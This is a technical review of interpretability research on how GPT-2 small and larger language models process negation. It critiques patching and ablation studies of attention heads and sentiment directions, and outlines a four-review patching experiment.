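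To choose the heads, they saved activations at the last token of the affirmative prefix and copied them into the same place in the negated run, first for a whole layer's attention output and then for one head at a time. Layers 4 and 5 had the largest effects, and heads 5.11 and 4.4 had the largest among individual heads. Copying in these heads' affirmative outputs raised the score.

The position they chose limits what the experiment can show about reversal. If the prefix ends just before the verb, its last token is the negator, or the "'t" of "can't", and the model has not yet processed the word being negated. In "not good", Tigges and colleagues observed the reversal at "good". Heads 5.11 and 4.4 may therefore help GPT-2 small predict what comes after "cannot" without contributing to that reversal.

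The researchers ran two further interventions on the leading heads, using the held-out pairs. They first ablated the heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last token of the negated prefix, and the mean score rose. Then, in what they call a rescue, they replaced the zeros with the heads' outputs from the affirmative run, and the score rose further. They conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient.

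A rescue would normally bring the model back towards its original behaviour, but this one moved it further away. It also repeats the patch that first identified these heads, because setting a head's output to zero and then overwriting it with the affirmative output has the same result as overwriting it directly. The rescue shows that the effect carries over to new sentences, but it adds no evidence about whether the heads are sufficient for negation.

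Even stranger, the affirmative outputs raised the score. All the interventions change only the negated run, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less likely there. Suppose log P is −3 after the affirmative prefix and −4 after the negated one, which gives a score of 1. Copying everything from the affirmative run would raise log P in the negated run to −3 and reduce the score to 0. A patch that carries part of the affirmative meaning should therefore lower a positive score. The mean for the ability template is 0.96, and the balanced sample contains 88% of that template's examples, so the starting score was almost certainly positive and should have fallen.

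The target was most likely when the heads kept their own outputs from the negated run, less likely when those outputs were set to zero, and least likely when they were replaced with outputs from the affirmative run. The simplest reading is that after a negator these heads make the target more likely, partly offsetting the drop that other components cause. The averages could hide a more complicated pattern, because about 40% of the ability examples start with a negative score, and for those a rise moves the score towards 0.

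Al Mofael and colleagues suggest instead that, in their templates, the heads may carry a bias towards affirmative statements, so that removing the heads helps the model respond correctly to the negator. But a correct response means a lower score on the paper's scale, and the ablation raised the score, so the suggestion contradicts the result it is meant to explain.

If the scale is read the other way round, the idea explains only one of the two results. When the target is the affirmative completion, a higher score means a stronger response to the negator, so an ablation that removes an affirmative bias should raise the score, as it did. But putting the heads' affirmative outputs into the negated run should then strengthen the bias and lower the score. The score rose again, so neither reading fits both interventions.

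The selected heads do influence what GPT-2 small predicts after a negator, though it is unclear what they contribute. Their effect was in the same direction with all five negators, and the score barely changed when the researchers ablated randomly chosen heads instead.

### The effect on xNot360

Al Mofael and colleagues then tested eight of the heads, without reselecting them, on the outside benchmark xNot360. The mean score fell from 0.762 to 0.755 after ablation and rose to 0.764 after the rescue. The drop of 0.007 means that ablation made the average target about 0.7% more likely, in relative terms, after the negated prefix. The negator itself had made the target less likely by a factor of about 2.1.

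They describe the benchmark as 360 naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. However, Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) report in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* that they wrote the sentences in their dataset from templates, and that only 180 of the 360 pairs negate each other. The other 180 are meant to catch models that react merely to the word "not". For example, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" does not negate "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam". A mean over all 360 pairs therefore mixes pairs where the meaning should reverse with pairs where it should not.

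Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to judge whether the second sentence of each pair negates the first. It output "yes" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. The task requires following a question about two sentences, so GPT-2 could fail it and still use negators when predicting the next word. But the result is a poor basis for assuming that the model handles these pairs correctly.

Ablation lowered the score on xNot360, whereas it raised the score on the ability sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads amplify negators on xNot360, so ablating them does slight harm. But a higher score means harm on their scale, so the drop is inconsistent with that explanation. Because the effect is so small and half the pairs in the set are not negations, the drop may not need an explanation.

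### Why the studies disagree about layers

Published studies place negation in three parts of the same 12-layer model. Tigges and colleagues saw negated words change sign after a few layers, Al Mofael and colleagues found heads involved in negation in layers 4 to 6, and Hatua attributed negation mainly to layers 8 to 11. All three results can be right, because each depends on where and how the researchers measured.

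Two reviews are identical except that one says "very bad" and the other says "not bad." Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at that one token, so copying the vector at "not" into the other run reproduces the entire difference in output, and copying any other vector does nothing. After the last layer, only the vector at the final token affects the next word, so copying that vector alone reproduces the difference. In between, the information travels from "not" to "bad" and on to later tokens. A researcher who copies only the vector at "not" will therefore find the largest effects in early layers, and one who copies only the vector at the final token will find them in late layers, even if the reversal happens at "bad" in layer 4.

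This may explain why Hatua found the largest effects in late layers. Hatua does not say which tokens the patches covered in the negation tests. The patches cannot have replaced the whole residual stream at every token, because that would reproduce the second run exactly at any layer, and the effects differed between layers. If the patches covered only the last token, their effect would tend to grow with depth for any kind of change. The results fit this pattern. The total effect rises steadily from layer 0 to layer 11, by a factor of 6.7, and for 13 of the 15 kinds of change the three largest effects are in layers 9, 10 and 11.

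The counts are inconsistent. If 13 of the 15 kinds have their strongest effects in layers 9 to 11, at most two can peak in the first three layers, but the paper lists seven that do, including double negation. This makes the reported layer 1 peak for double negation doubtful. Some of the pairs also differ in length. Changing "nice" to "not nice" moves every later word one position, so patching by position would put one word's vector where another's belongs. The probe that measured sentiment was 95% accurate on held-out examples, but Hatua gives no separate figure for negated sentences. If the probe did worse on those, some of the measured shifts would reflect its mistakes.

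Results from a larger model show directly that the layers with the greatest effect depend on which tokens are examined. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced how Gemma 3-12B handles questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They used the same questions and method to study two paths through the model. Information flowing from the negator to words like "the capital of" had its greatest effect in layers 8 to 11, and information flowing from those words to the last token of the prompt did so in layers 22 to 25.

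| Study | Model | Where the researchers measured | What they measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2 small | The negated word | Sentiment activation | Sign changes after a few layers |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Last token before the target | Probability of one target word | 4 to 6 |
| Hatua | GPT-2 small | Not stated for negation | Output of a sentiment classifier | 8 to 11 |
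| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | Path from the negator | Preference between two answers | 8 to 11 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | Path to the last token | Preference between two answers | 22 to 25 |

The tasks also differ, so different components could perform them. The model has to combine a negator with facts about birds to complete "A bird cannot", but with an opinion to judge "not nice". To settle the order of events for sentiment, one experiment would have to measure several tokens on the same prompts with the same score.

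### The nearest published test

No published study appears to have traced how GPT-2 small processes "not good" in a movie review. The closest work is part of *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026), which studies how models rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment. Some of its prompts have the form "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is not", where the correct next word is "good". The researchers used 200 pairs of words for each type of prompt and measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 raised the score of the correct word relative to its opposite.

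Heads 10.1 and 10.4 helped. Both belong to the nine-head circuit for plain reviews, where they read the adjective directly, and here they carry the earlier "good" to the end of the prompt. But a model could get this prompt right by repeating the adjective and ignoring "not". In the matching prompts without "not", where the right answer is "bad", the same two heads push towards the wrong answer, so they seem to do the same thing with or without "not".

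In a more informative intervention, the researchers took the prompts without "not" and multiplied the value vector that head 10.1 reads from "good" by a negative number, which reverses everything the head copies from that word. GPT-2 then preferred the opposite adjective more often. So if something earlier in the model had already reversed the sentiment of "good", this head could probably pass the reversed value on. But the intervention only roughly imitates what a negator might do, because it flips the whole vector and some of the multipliers were as large as 1,024.

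### Four reviews for the missing experiment

The test that would join the two lines of evidence needs only a small change to the movie-review template. The researcher removes "I VERBed it", because "I enjoyed it" would give away the answer, and writes reviews of the form:

"I thought this movie was not good. Conclusion: This movie is"

The other three versions use "very good", "not bad" and "very bad". "Not" and "very" are each a single token in GPT-2, so all four prompts have the same length if the adjectives are also single tokens. Corresponding words then have the same position in each version, so the researcher can copy activations between them without the misalignment in Hatua's pairs.

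The score can be the logit difference that Tigges and colleagues used, with mild words added to both the positive and negative answer lists. Their answers were strong words like "great" and "terrible", but "not bad" more naturally leads to something like "decent" or "fine". The researcher should also check that the listed words receive a reasonable share of the probability.

"Very" brings a complication of its own, because it strengthens the adjective. Suppose that "good" scores +2 and "very good" +3, that "bad" and "very bad" score −2 and −3, and that the model ignores "not" completely. The interaction is then

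[2 − 3] − [−2 − (−3)] = −2

which looks like a small shift caused by negation. A stricter requirement avoids the mistake: "not bad" must score higher than "not good". A model that ignores "not" cannot meet it. The researcher can also repeat the test with a word that does not strengthen the adjective, such as "also".

This check has to come before any patching, since GPT-2 small may fail it. A researcher can keep only the adjective pairs that the model handles correctly, as Tigges and colleagues did with Treebank phrases, but some pairs will pass by luck. It is safer to select pairs using one prompt ending, such as "Conclusion: This movie is", and run the experiment with another, such as "Overall the movie was very". If few pairs pass, either the change of sign at negated words has little influence on the model's judgement of a review, or later components override it.

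### Patching from "not" to the answer

If the model passes, the researcher copies one vector at a time from the "not bad" run into the "very bad" run, at the negator, the adjective, the second "movie" or the final "is". With four positions and 12 layers, each pair of prompts needs 48 patches, few enough to run them all. The results would show where the information is after each layer, which none of the three GPT-2 studies shows.

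A recovery score puts the patches on one scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the logit difference in the run that supplies the activation, here "not bad", and "corrupted" is the one in the run that receives it, "very bad". Some illustrative numbers show how to read it. Suppose that "not bad" scores +0.6 and "very bad" scores −2.4. The researcher copies the vector at "bad" after layer 5, and the score in the "very bad" run rises to −0.3. Then

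recovery = (−0.3 + 2.4) / (0.6 + 2.4) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70

The vector carries 70% of the difference between the two reviews, but the logit difference is still negative, so the model would still call the film bad. With these numbers, the answer changes only when recovery exceeds 0.80. A score above 1 means the patch overshot, and a score below 0 means it pushed the answer the wrong way.

Applying the formula would have revealed the difficulty with Al Mofael and colleagues' rescue. On xNot360, a complete copy from the affirmative run would lower NES from 0.762 to 0, but the rescue raised it to 0.764. The recovery is (0.764 − 0.762) / (0 − 0.762), or about −0.003.

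Yoon and colleagues used a score of the same form and patched in both directions, from the original question into the negated one and vice versa. In the movie-review test, the reverse patch puts the vector from "very bad" into the "not bad" run. If this patch removed only 40% of the difference while the forward patch restored 70%, the vector at "bad" would be enough to produce most of the effect, but the model would have another way to produce it when that vector is missing.

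A few pairs with almost equal scores can dominate the average recovery. If "not bad" scores −2.2 and "very bad" −2.4, the denominator is 0.2, and a meaningless change of 0.3 counts as a recovery of 150%. The researcher can avoid this by averaging the logit differences over all pairs before dividing.

The same patches should also be run between "not good" and "very good", where a patch that carries the negation must make the answer more negative. A patch that makes both answers more positive has only biased the model towards praise.

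### The route to the adjective

The full vector at "bad" may contain more than a reversed sentiment. Replacing only its sentiment activation directly tests whether the change of sign that Tigges and colleagues observed matters to the answer. If this recovers nearly as much as replacing the full vector, the change of sign matters. If it recovers little, the model probably uses other information at "bad".

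Path patching then traces how the negation got there by replacing only the part of a head's output at "bad" that comes from "not". Yoon and colleagues patched attention paths in this way, several layers at a time. In GPT-2 small, the obvious candidates are heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11, which feed the neuron L3N1605, and Al Mofael and colleagues' heads 4.4 and 5.11. The last two have been shown to matter only at the last token of a prefix, so this would be their first test at a negated word.

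L5N671 is a better neuron to test than L3N1605, which is specific to "hesitate". L5N671 responds to negative words after contractions, so the researcher could compare "wasn't bad" with "was very bad". These phrases match in length because GPT-2 splits "wasn't" into two tokens. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average should make the model's answer after "wasn't bad" more negative and barely change its answers for the other reviews. No one has published a candidate neuron for "not good". To find candidates, the researcher could split the change in sentiment activation at "good" into individual neurons' contributions, then ablate the largest contributors together.

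Patching at the second "movie" tests whether the circuit for plain reviews also handles negated ones. Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 write the circuit's summary there. If copying only their outputs from "not bad" makes the answer more positive, the summary contains the reversed sentiment. The researcher can then repeat the patch while restoring the original vector at "bad" as input to these heads. If the effect disappears, the reversal reached them through the adjective, but if it survives, they must have received the negation by another route, perhaps directly from "not".

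### Controls

Most of the necessary controls already exist in separate studies. Al Mofael and colleagues ablated random heads and also copied a run's own activations back into it, which changed nothing, as expected. Yoon and colleagues compared their selected heads and neurons with matched random ones, on prompts they had not used for the selection. For GPT-2 small, a fair control would be a random head from the same layer as the head under test, with an output of similar size.

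Random directions are a weak control. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average only 1/768 of the squared difference between two vectors. Patching along it changes almost nothing, whatever that difference represents. A stronger control is a direction perpendicular to the sentiment direction, along which "not bad" and "very bad" differ by the same amount. If patching along this direction works equally well, the effect is not specific to sentiment.

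A patch at "bad" can change where later heads attend or what value they read from "bad". To separate these effects, a researcher can run each patch twice, once with the attention patterns frozen, as Tigges and colleagues did with their stories about parties, and once without. If the patch works only when attention is free to change, later heads respond to the negation by attending elsewhere, and the value they read from "bad" may never have been reversed.

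The researcher should fit the sentiment direction and choose the heads and neurons using one set of adjectives, then report results on another, to check that the result doesn't depend on a few words. Some negators should be held out in the same way, because a component that works for "not" but fails for "never" handles only one word. The phrase "not only good" is also a useful control, because it contains "not" but remains positive.

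### Self-repair and misleading patches

Two problems would remain even with these controls, and Tigges and colleagues list both among the limitations of their own work. The first is self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.3 because later components make up the other 0.7. The ablation alone would make the head look unimportant. To detect this, the researcher can repeat the ablation with all later components held at their original outputs, and the head's full direct effect should reappear. Self-repair is likely in negation, because a model could reverse "bad" at the word itself and still correct the summary later if that failed.

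The second hazard is that a directional patch can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. The risk is greatest with DAS, which searches for the direction that changes the output most. One warning sign would be a directional patch that recovers more than patching the full vector at the same position does.

A more direct check splits the sentiment direction into the part that later components use and the part they don't, then patches along the first part alone. If the sentiment direction is genuine, most of the effect should remain. In the two-part example from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the part that influences the output is 0 for both positive and negative words, so patching it alone would replace a 0 with a 0 and the apparent effect would vanish.

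## What larger models show about negation

Most research on negation in larger models is about facts, so it applies only partly to sentiment. Sentiment has two poles, so someone who reads that a film is "not bad" has a fair idea of what it is instead, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out Madrid and leaves every other city open. A model could well carry information about "not" to the word it negates in the same way in both cases, but it probably chooses a replacement answer differently.

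### Models that respond to "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and the same sentence with "not" in place of "indeed" should lead to "dog". They compared the two answers with a logit difference:

D = logit(dog) − logit(frog)

The model gets the negated prompt right if D is above zero on that prompt. It is sensitive to negation if D is higher after "not" than after "indeed". If D rises from −5 after "indeed" to −1 after "not", the model is sensitive to negation but still prefers "frog", which in the terms used for sentiment is a shift without a reversal.

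| Model | Right, affirmative | Right, negated | Sensitive | Right, negated, without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Negation shifts the models' output in the right direction for almost every prompt pair, yet the models get only about half of the negated prompts right. Zhou and colleagues think this is because something in the models biases them towards the affirmative answer, rather than because they are guessing. In saved versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, which guessing would not explain.

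The last column of the table comes from an ablation. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let a token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. The heads in those layers could no longer bring in anything from the rest of the sentence. In Llama, this worked best when it began at the seventeenth of 32 layers, where it raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The gain is somewhat overstated because they picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts, but it is too large and too consistent across models to dismiss. It implies that late heads were promoting answers such as "frog" despite the "not".

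GPT-2 small may have the same problem with sentiment. If the sentiment of "good" is still positive when heads 10.1 and 10.4 copy it to the end of the prompt, they will push the model away from the correct answer for "not good".

### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B get negation right when they do. They first took the vectors at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", reduced them to two dimensions, and fitted a linear classifier to tell negated from affirmative prompts. By layer 4 of Llama the classifier's accuracy was close to perfect, so early heads must already have brought information about "not" to this position. The classifier shows only that this information is present. The information could be just a mark that the word is negated, like the one in the two-neuron construction.

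The next step happens at the end of the prompt. The researchers blocked attention there in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and Llama's accuracy fell sharply when the blocked layers were around layer 14. They then examined the output of the heads in these layers with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector makes more or less likely. The heads made "solid" more likely for "not gas" and "inland" more likely for "not located near the ocean".

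Zhou and colleagues used a second language model, gpt-oss-120b, to search the whole dataset for such words. They found words related to the negated phrase as a whole among the top promoted words in over 80% of examples, and words related to the original concept among the most suppressed in over 30%. They conclude that both construction and suppression occur, but that construction is more important.

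The comparison of 80% with 30% is less solid than the examples. A prompt counted as a match if even one related word appeared in the top ten at any of nine layers, so each prompt had 90 chances to match. The same count on affirmative prompts would show how many matches arise without negation. Suppressed words may also be harder to recognise, since the researchers found that individual features in later MLPs usually promoted words that made sense together but suppressed words that mostly did not.

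These later features support the idea that MLPs finish processing the negation. After the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But Zhou and colleagues checked about 20 prompts by hand and found readable features of this kind for only eight.

### Repeated answers and a shared negation signal

Yoon and colleagues built a much larger test, with about 105,000 pairs of questions on facts, logic and images. They took the questions that each model had answered correctly and asked them again with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The eight models repeated their original answers 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%, so the problem is not confined to small open models. Some of the questions are odd, however, and a person asked "What is never the capital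 of India?" might also wonder whether it contained a mistake.

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right type, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were confident of it and when it was their usual reply to negated questions of that type.

Yoon and colleagues examined what negation changes inside Gemma 3-12B by subtracting the final-token vector of each original question from that of its negated version. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions even though the answers differed. Their average cosine similarity to their mean, which the researchers call the negation signal, reached 0.853 at layer 22. Subtracting this signal around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

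The signal had much less effect in some other models. This table compares the share of original answers before and after the researchers subtracted the signal once, at one layer and at its natural strength:

| Model | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

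Layer 24 was probably too late for Llama. Across all layers, the subtraction had its largest effect in that model at layer 13. In a separate test on factual questions, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the signal at layer 14 and kept doing so while the model generated its answer. This undid about 21% of the change in preference that negation had caused. Both layers are close to where Zhou and colleagues found the important attention heads in the base version of the same model, even though the studies used very different prompts.

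After the signal reaches the final token in Gemma 3-12B, some later heads stop retrieving the original answer. Head 31.13, for example, gives 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original question but only 8.6% in the negated one. Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of", which specify the type of answer required. Certain MLP neurons then favour particular answers of that type.

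Restoring five selected attention heads to their values from the original question undid 21.4% of the change in preference, and restoring 256 selected neurons undid 24.7%. Restoring both undid 35.2%, less than the sum of the two, so their effects overlap. Restoring random sets of the same size undid at most 2.2%.

On questions where the model repeated its answer, these changes still occurred but were weaker. The attention of head 31.13 to the answer words fell only to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. When they strengthened the correction by removing what selected heads took from the answer words and doubling the neurons' response, the rate of repetition fell from 100% to 57.6%. However, they found no evidence that the original answer had stronger support in failures. In all four models they examined, the answer words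 gave it no more support through these heads in failures than in successes.

Their remedy also suggests that the models' response to "not" has the right direction and too little strength. They trained Gemma 3-12B towards a target of the form

target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

where β is at least 1 and grows until another answer is far enough ahead of the original one. With β at 1, the target is what the model already does. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the dataset used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other five.

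### Two meanings of suppression

Yoon and colleagues treat suppression as central and Zhou and colleagues treat it as secondary, but the two groups measured different things. If a head raises the score of "Madrid" by 3 in the original question and by 0.5 in the negated one, Yoon and colleagues count this as suppression, because the head supports the answer less than before. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the negated prompt alone and looked for words whose scores the heads lower. "Madrid" would not be among them, since the head still raises its score slightly. The 30% figure from Zhou and colleagues therefore leaves out much of what Yoon and colleagues count as suppression.

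Construction has a similar ambiguity. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the heads promoted "America" for "not in Asia". The model may have computed a meaning for the whole phrase, or it may default to "America" among continents whenever a "not" is present. Comparing "not in Asia" with "not in America" would help distinguish these explanations. Yoon and colleagues found the second pattern in Gemma 3-12B, where the changes within a category favoured similar answers whatever the original answer was.

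Promoting the same answer every time often works for negated facts, because "Paris" is correct for nearly every question about which city is not the capital of a given country. It doesn't work for sentiment, where always promoting "bad" would apply the same penalty whether the negated word was "good" or "bad". Suppressing the original answer avoids this problem, because sentiment has only two poles and weakening either favours the other. Of the processes that Yoon and colleagues describe, suppression is therefore the better candidate for explaining a reversal of sentiment.

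Even their neurons do not fit into a single category. Restoring the 256 neurons made the original answer about 58 times as likely and the new answer about one-twelfth as likely, so in normal operation they seem to both promote the original answer and suppress the new one. But when the researchers doubled the neurons' response, both answers became less likely. The original fell far more, so the new answer became more likely relative to it.

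*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of facts in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, is closer to Yoon and colleagues' account. It found that the models first merge negation with information about the relation, such as "capital of", then pass the result to the final token in the middle and later layers, where one effect is that the model attends less to the subject. The study found no single late switch that flips the answer.

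The two explanations of why models fail may also overlap. Zhou and colleagues would classify a late head that keeps reading "Spain" and writing "Madrid" as a harmful shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues would classify it as insufficiently suppressed. Applying both analyses to the same model and questions would show how often they pick out the same heads.

### Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment

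The closest evidence on sentiment itself comes from smaller models. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B to study prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the right continuation is "bad".

In GPT-2, several heads compete at the final "is":

| Head | Reads | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | The label "Negative" | "bad" |
| 9.7 and 10.7 | "good" | "bad" |
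| 10.1 and 10.4 | "good" | "good" |

Heads 10.1 and 10.4 preserve the sentiment of the input. The other heads and the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help transform it. The MLPs receive the label's sentiment through head 7.5, which also belongs to the circuit for plain reviews, where it copies sentiment to the second "movie". Head 7.5 may carry sentiment from whatever word is most relevant to the task.

Head 10.7 attends to "good" and raises the logit of "bad" relative to "good". It could be an antonym head that produces "bad", or it could just be lowering the score of "good", as Wang and colleagues had found it does with names it attends to. Nguyen and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two words, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

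Attention contributes more to reversing sentiment under negation in Pythia and Llama than in GPT-2, although all three have heads that preserve the original sentiment.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested head 7.5 on whole sentences from film reviews. When they multiplied the value vector that it reads from the label, over 90% of GPT-2's rewritten sentences changed sentiment, up from less than half. The amount of editing changed by less than 10%. Also reversing what head 10.1 reads from "good" worked no better than multiplying this vector alone, at least on the templated prompts.

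This is good evidence that GPT-2 can turn a positive sentence into a negative one, but the task is easier than negation because the label "Negative" specifies which sentiment to produce. With "not", a model has to work out the target sentiment from the adjective. In the prompts that end in "not", where the right answer is "good", most of the important heads switched between helping and hurting, as heads 10.1 and 10.4 did.

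### One axis or a separate mark

GPT-2 small could process "not good" by reversing the sign of the vector's component along the sentiment direction at "good". It could also leave the sentiment unchanged and add a marker in some other direction, which later components use. Studies of larger models offer more evidence for a marker than for a sign change, though they rarely test for a sign change.

Zhou and colleagues found a "not" direction at the negated phrase. They think the vector for "not Y" may be roughly the vector for "Y" plus a vector for "not".

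In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-27B. They used invented words so that the model could not rely on world knowledge, and identified a small set of sparse autoencoder features in layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". They could invert the model's logical state by intervening on these features. Ablating features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%.

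One set of features covers both "never" and "fail", which is a problem for "You never fail", where a model has to detect that the two words cancel out. The same researchers found that GPT-2 small scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. They take this as a sign that the model has no formal concept of negation. It could still reverse the sentiment of familiar phrases, which is a much simpler task.

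Yoon and colleagues' signal is shared across questions, as a mark would be, but it accounts for only part of the change. A cosine similarity of 0.853 means about 73% of the squared length of a typical difference lies along the shared direction (0.853² is about 0.73). The other 27% could hold information specific to the answer. Part of the shared direction may also have nothing to do with negation, because the negated question contains an extra word. Inserting a neutral word such as "really" instead would show how much of the shared direction comes from adding a word.

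The same subtraction would be informative for sentiment. Take the vector at "good" in "not good" and subtract the vector at "good" in "also good", then do the same for "bad". If "not" only adds a mark m, the two differences are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. If it only moves each word by r towards the opposite pole, they point in opposite directions and the similarity is −1. If it does both, and m is perpendicular to the sentiment direction d, then

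difference for good = m − r d

difference for bad = m + r d

cosine similarity = (|m|² − r²) / (|m|² + r²)

With a mark of length 3 and a movement of 2, the similarity is (9 − 4) / (9 + 4), or about 0.38, so a positive similarity does not rule out a reversal. Half the sum of the two differences gives the mark. Subtracting the first difference from the second and halving the result gives the movement along d. The interaction in the four-cell test is −2r, so it measures only the movement.

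Research on truth gives a worked example of a model that represents both. Earlier studies had found directions that separate true from false statements, but a direction fitted on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximated the vector at the end of a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

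Here μ is an average vector for statements of that kind, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated.

| Statement | Truth | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | True | + | + |
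| Bhopal is not in India | False | − | + |
| "Dos" means "enemy" | False | − | − |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" | True | + | − |

Adding "not" to a statement does not change its sign along t_P. This direction tracks whether the statement would be true without "not", while t_G tracks whether the statement as a whole is true. A fixed component for "not" itself would be separate from both, and would appear in μ if affirmative and negated statements have separate averages.

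In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Along t_G this was 98% of the time for affirmative and negated statements together. Along t_P it was close to 100% for affirmative statements and close to 0% for negated ones. A classifier that sees only affirmative statements cannot tell the two directions apart, so it learns a mixture. If it learns their sum, its ability to separate true from false negated statements depends on

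(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

which is zero when the two vectors have the same length.

The sentiment direction in GPT-2 small could be a mixture of the same kind, since Tigges and colleagues fitted it on reviews without negators. In a simple example, the vector g represents the sentiment of the phrase and w represents the sentiment of the word alone. They are at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1. Plain "good" is g + w, and a direction fitted on plain words points the same way. "Not good" is −g + w, which scores −1.34 along that direction, compared with +2.24 for plain "good". The sentiment of the phrase has fully reversed, but the score is only 60% as far from zero as before. If w were longer than g, the score would not change sign.

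An incomplete flip, like the 69% that k-means gave at the negated words in GPT-2 small, may therefore come from how the researchers fitted the direction rather than from an incomplete reversal. Fitting g and w separately would require negated phrases in the training set. It would also show whether the model keeps the original sentiment of "good", which a later head could still read, alongside the new one.

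It is unclear how far the comparison with truth holds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary a good deal with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the prompt's instructions. Directions that work for facts emerge in earlier layers than those for reasoning. A pair of sentiment directions fitted on one template, at one layer of GPT-2 small, might be just as limited.

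Models may process good and bad news at different depths. *Negative Before Positive* used activation patching on open models and found that negative outcomes had their main effect in early layers and positive ones in middle to late layers. Switching between good and bad news on the same topic still produced responses of opposite sign, as expected if both lie on a single axis. If GPT-2 small has a similar delay, "good" and "bad" could change sign at different depths after "not", and a test at one layer might find one reversal and miss the other.
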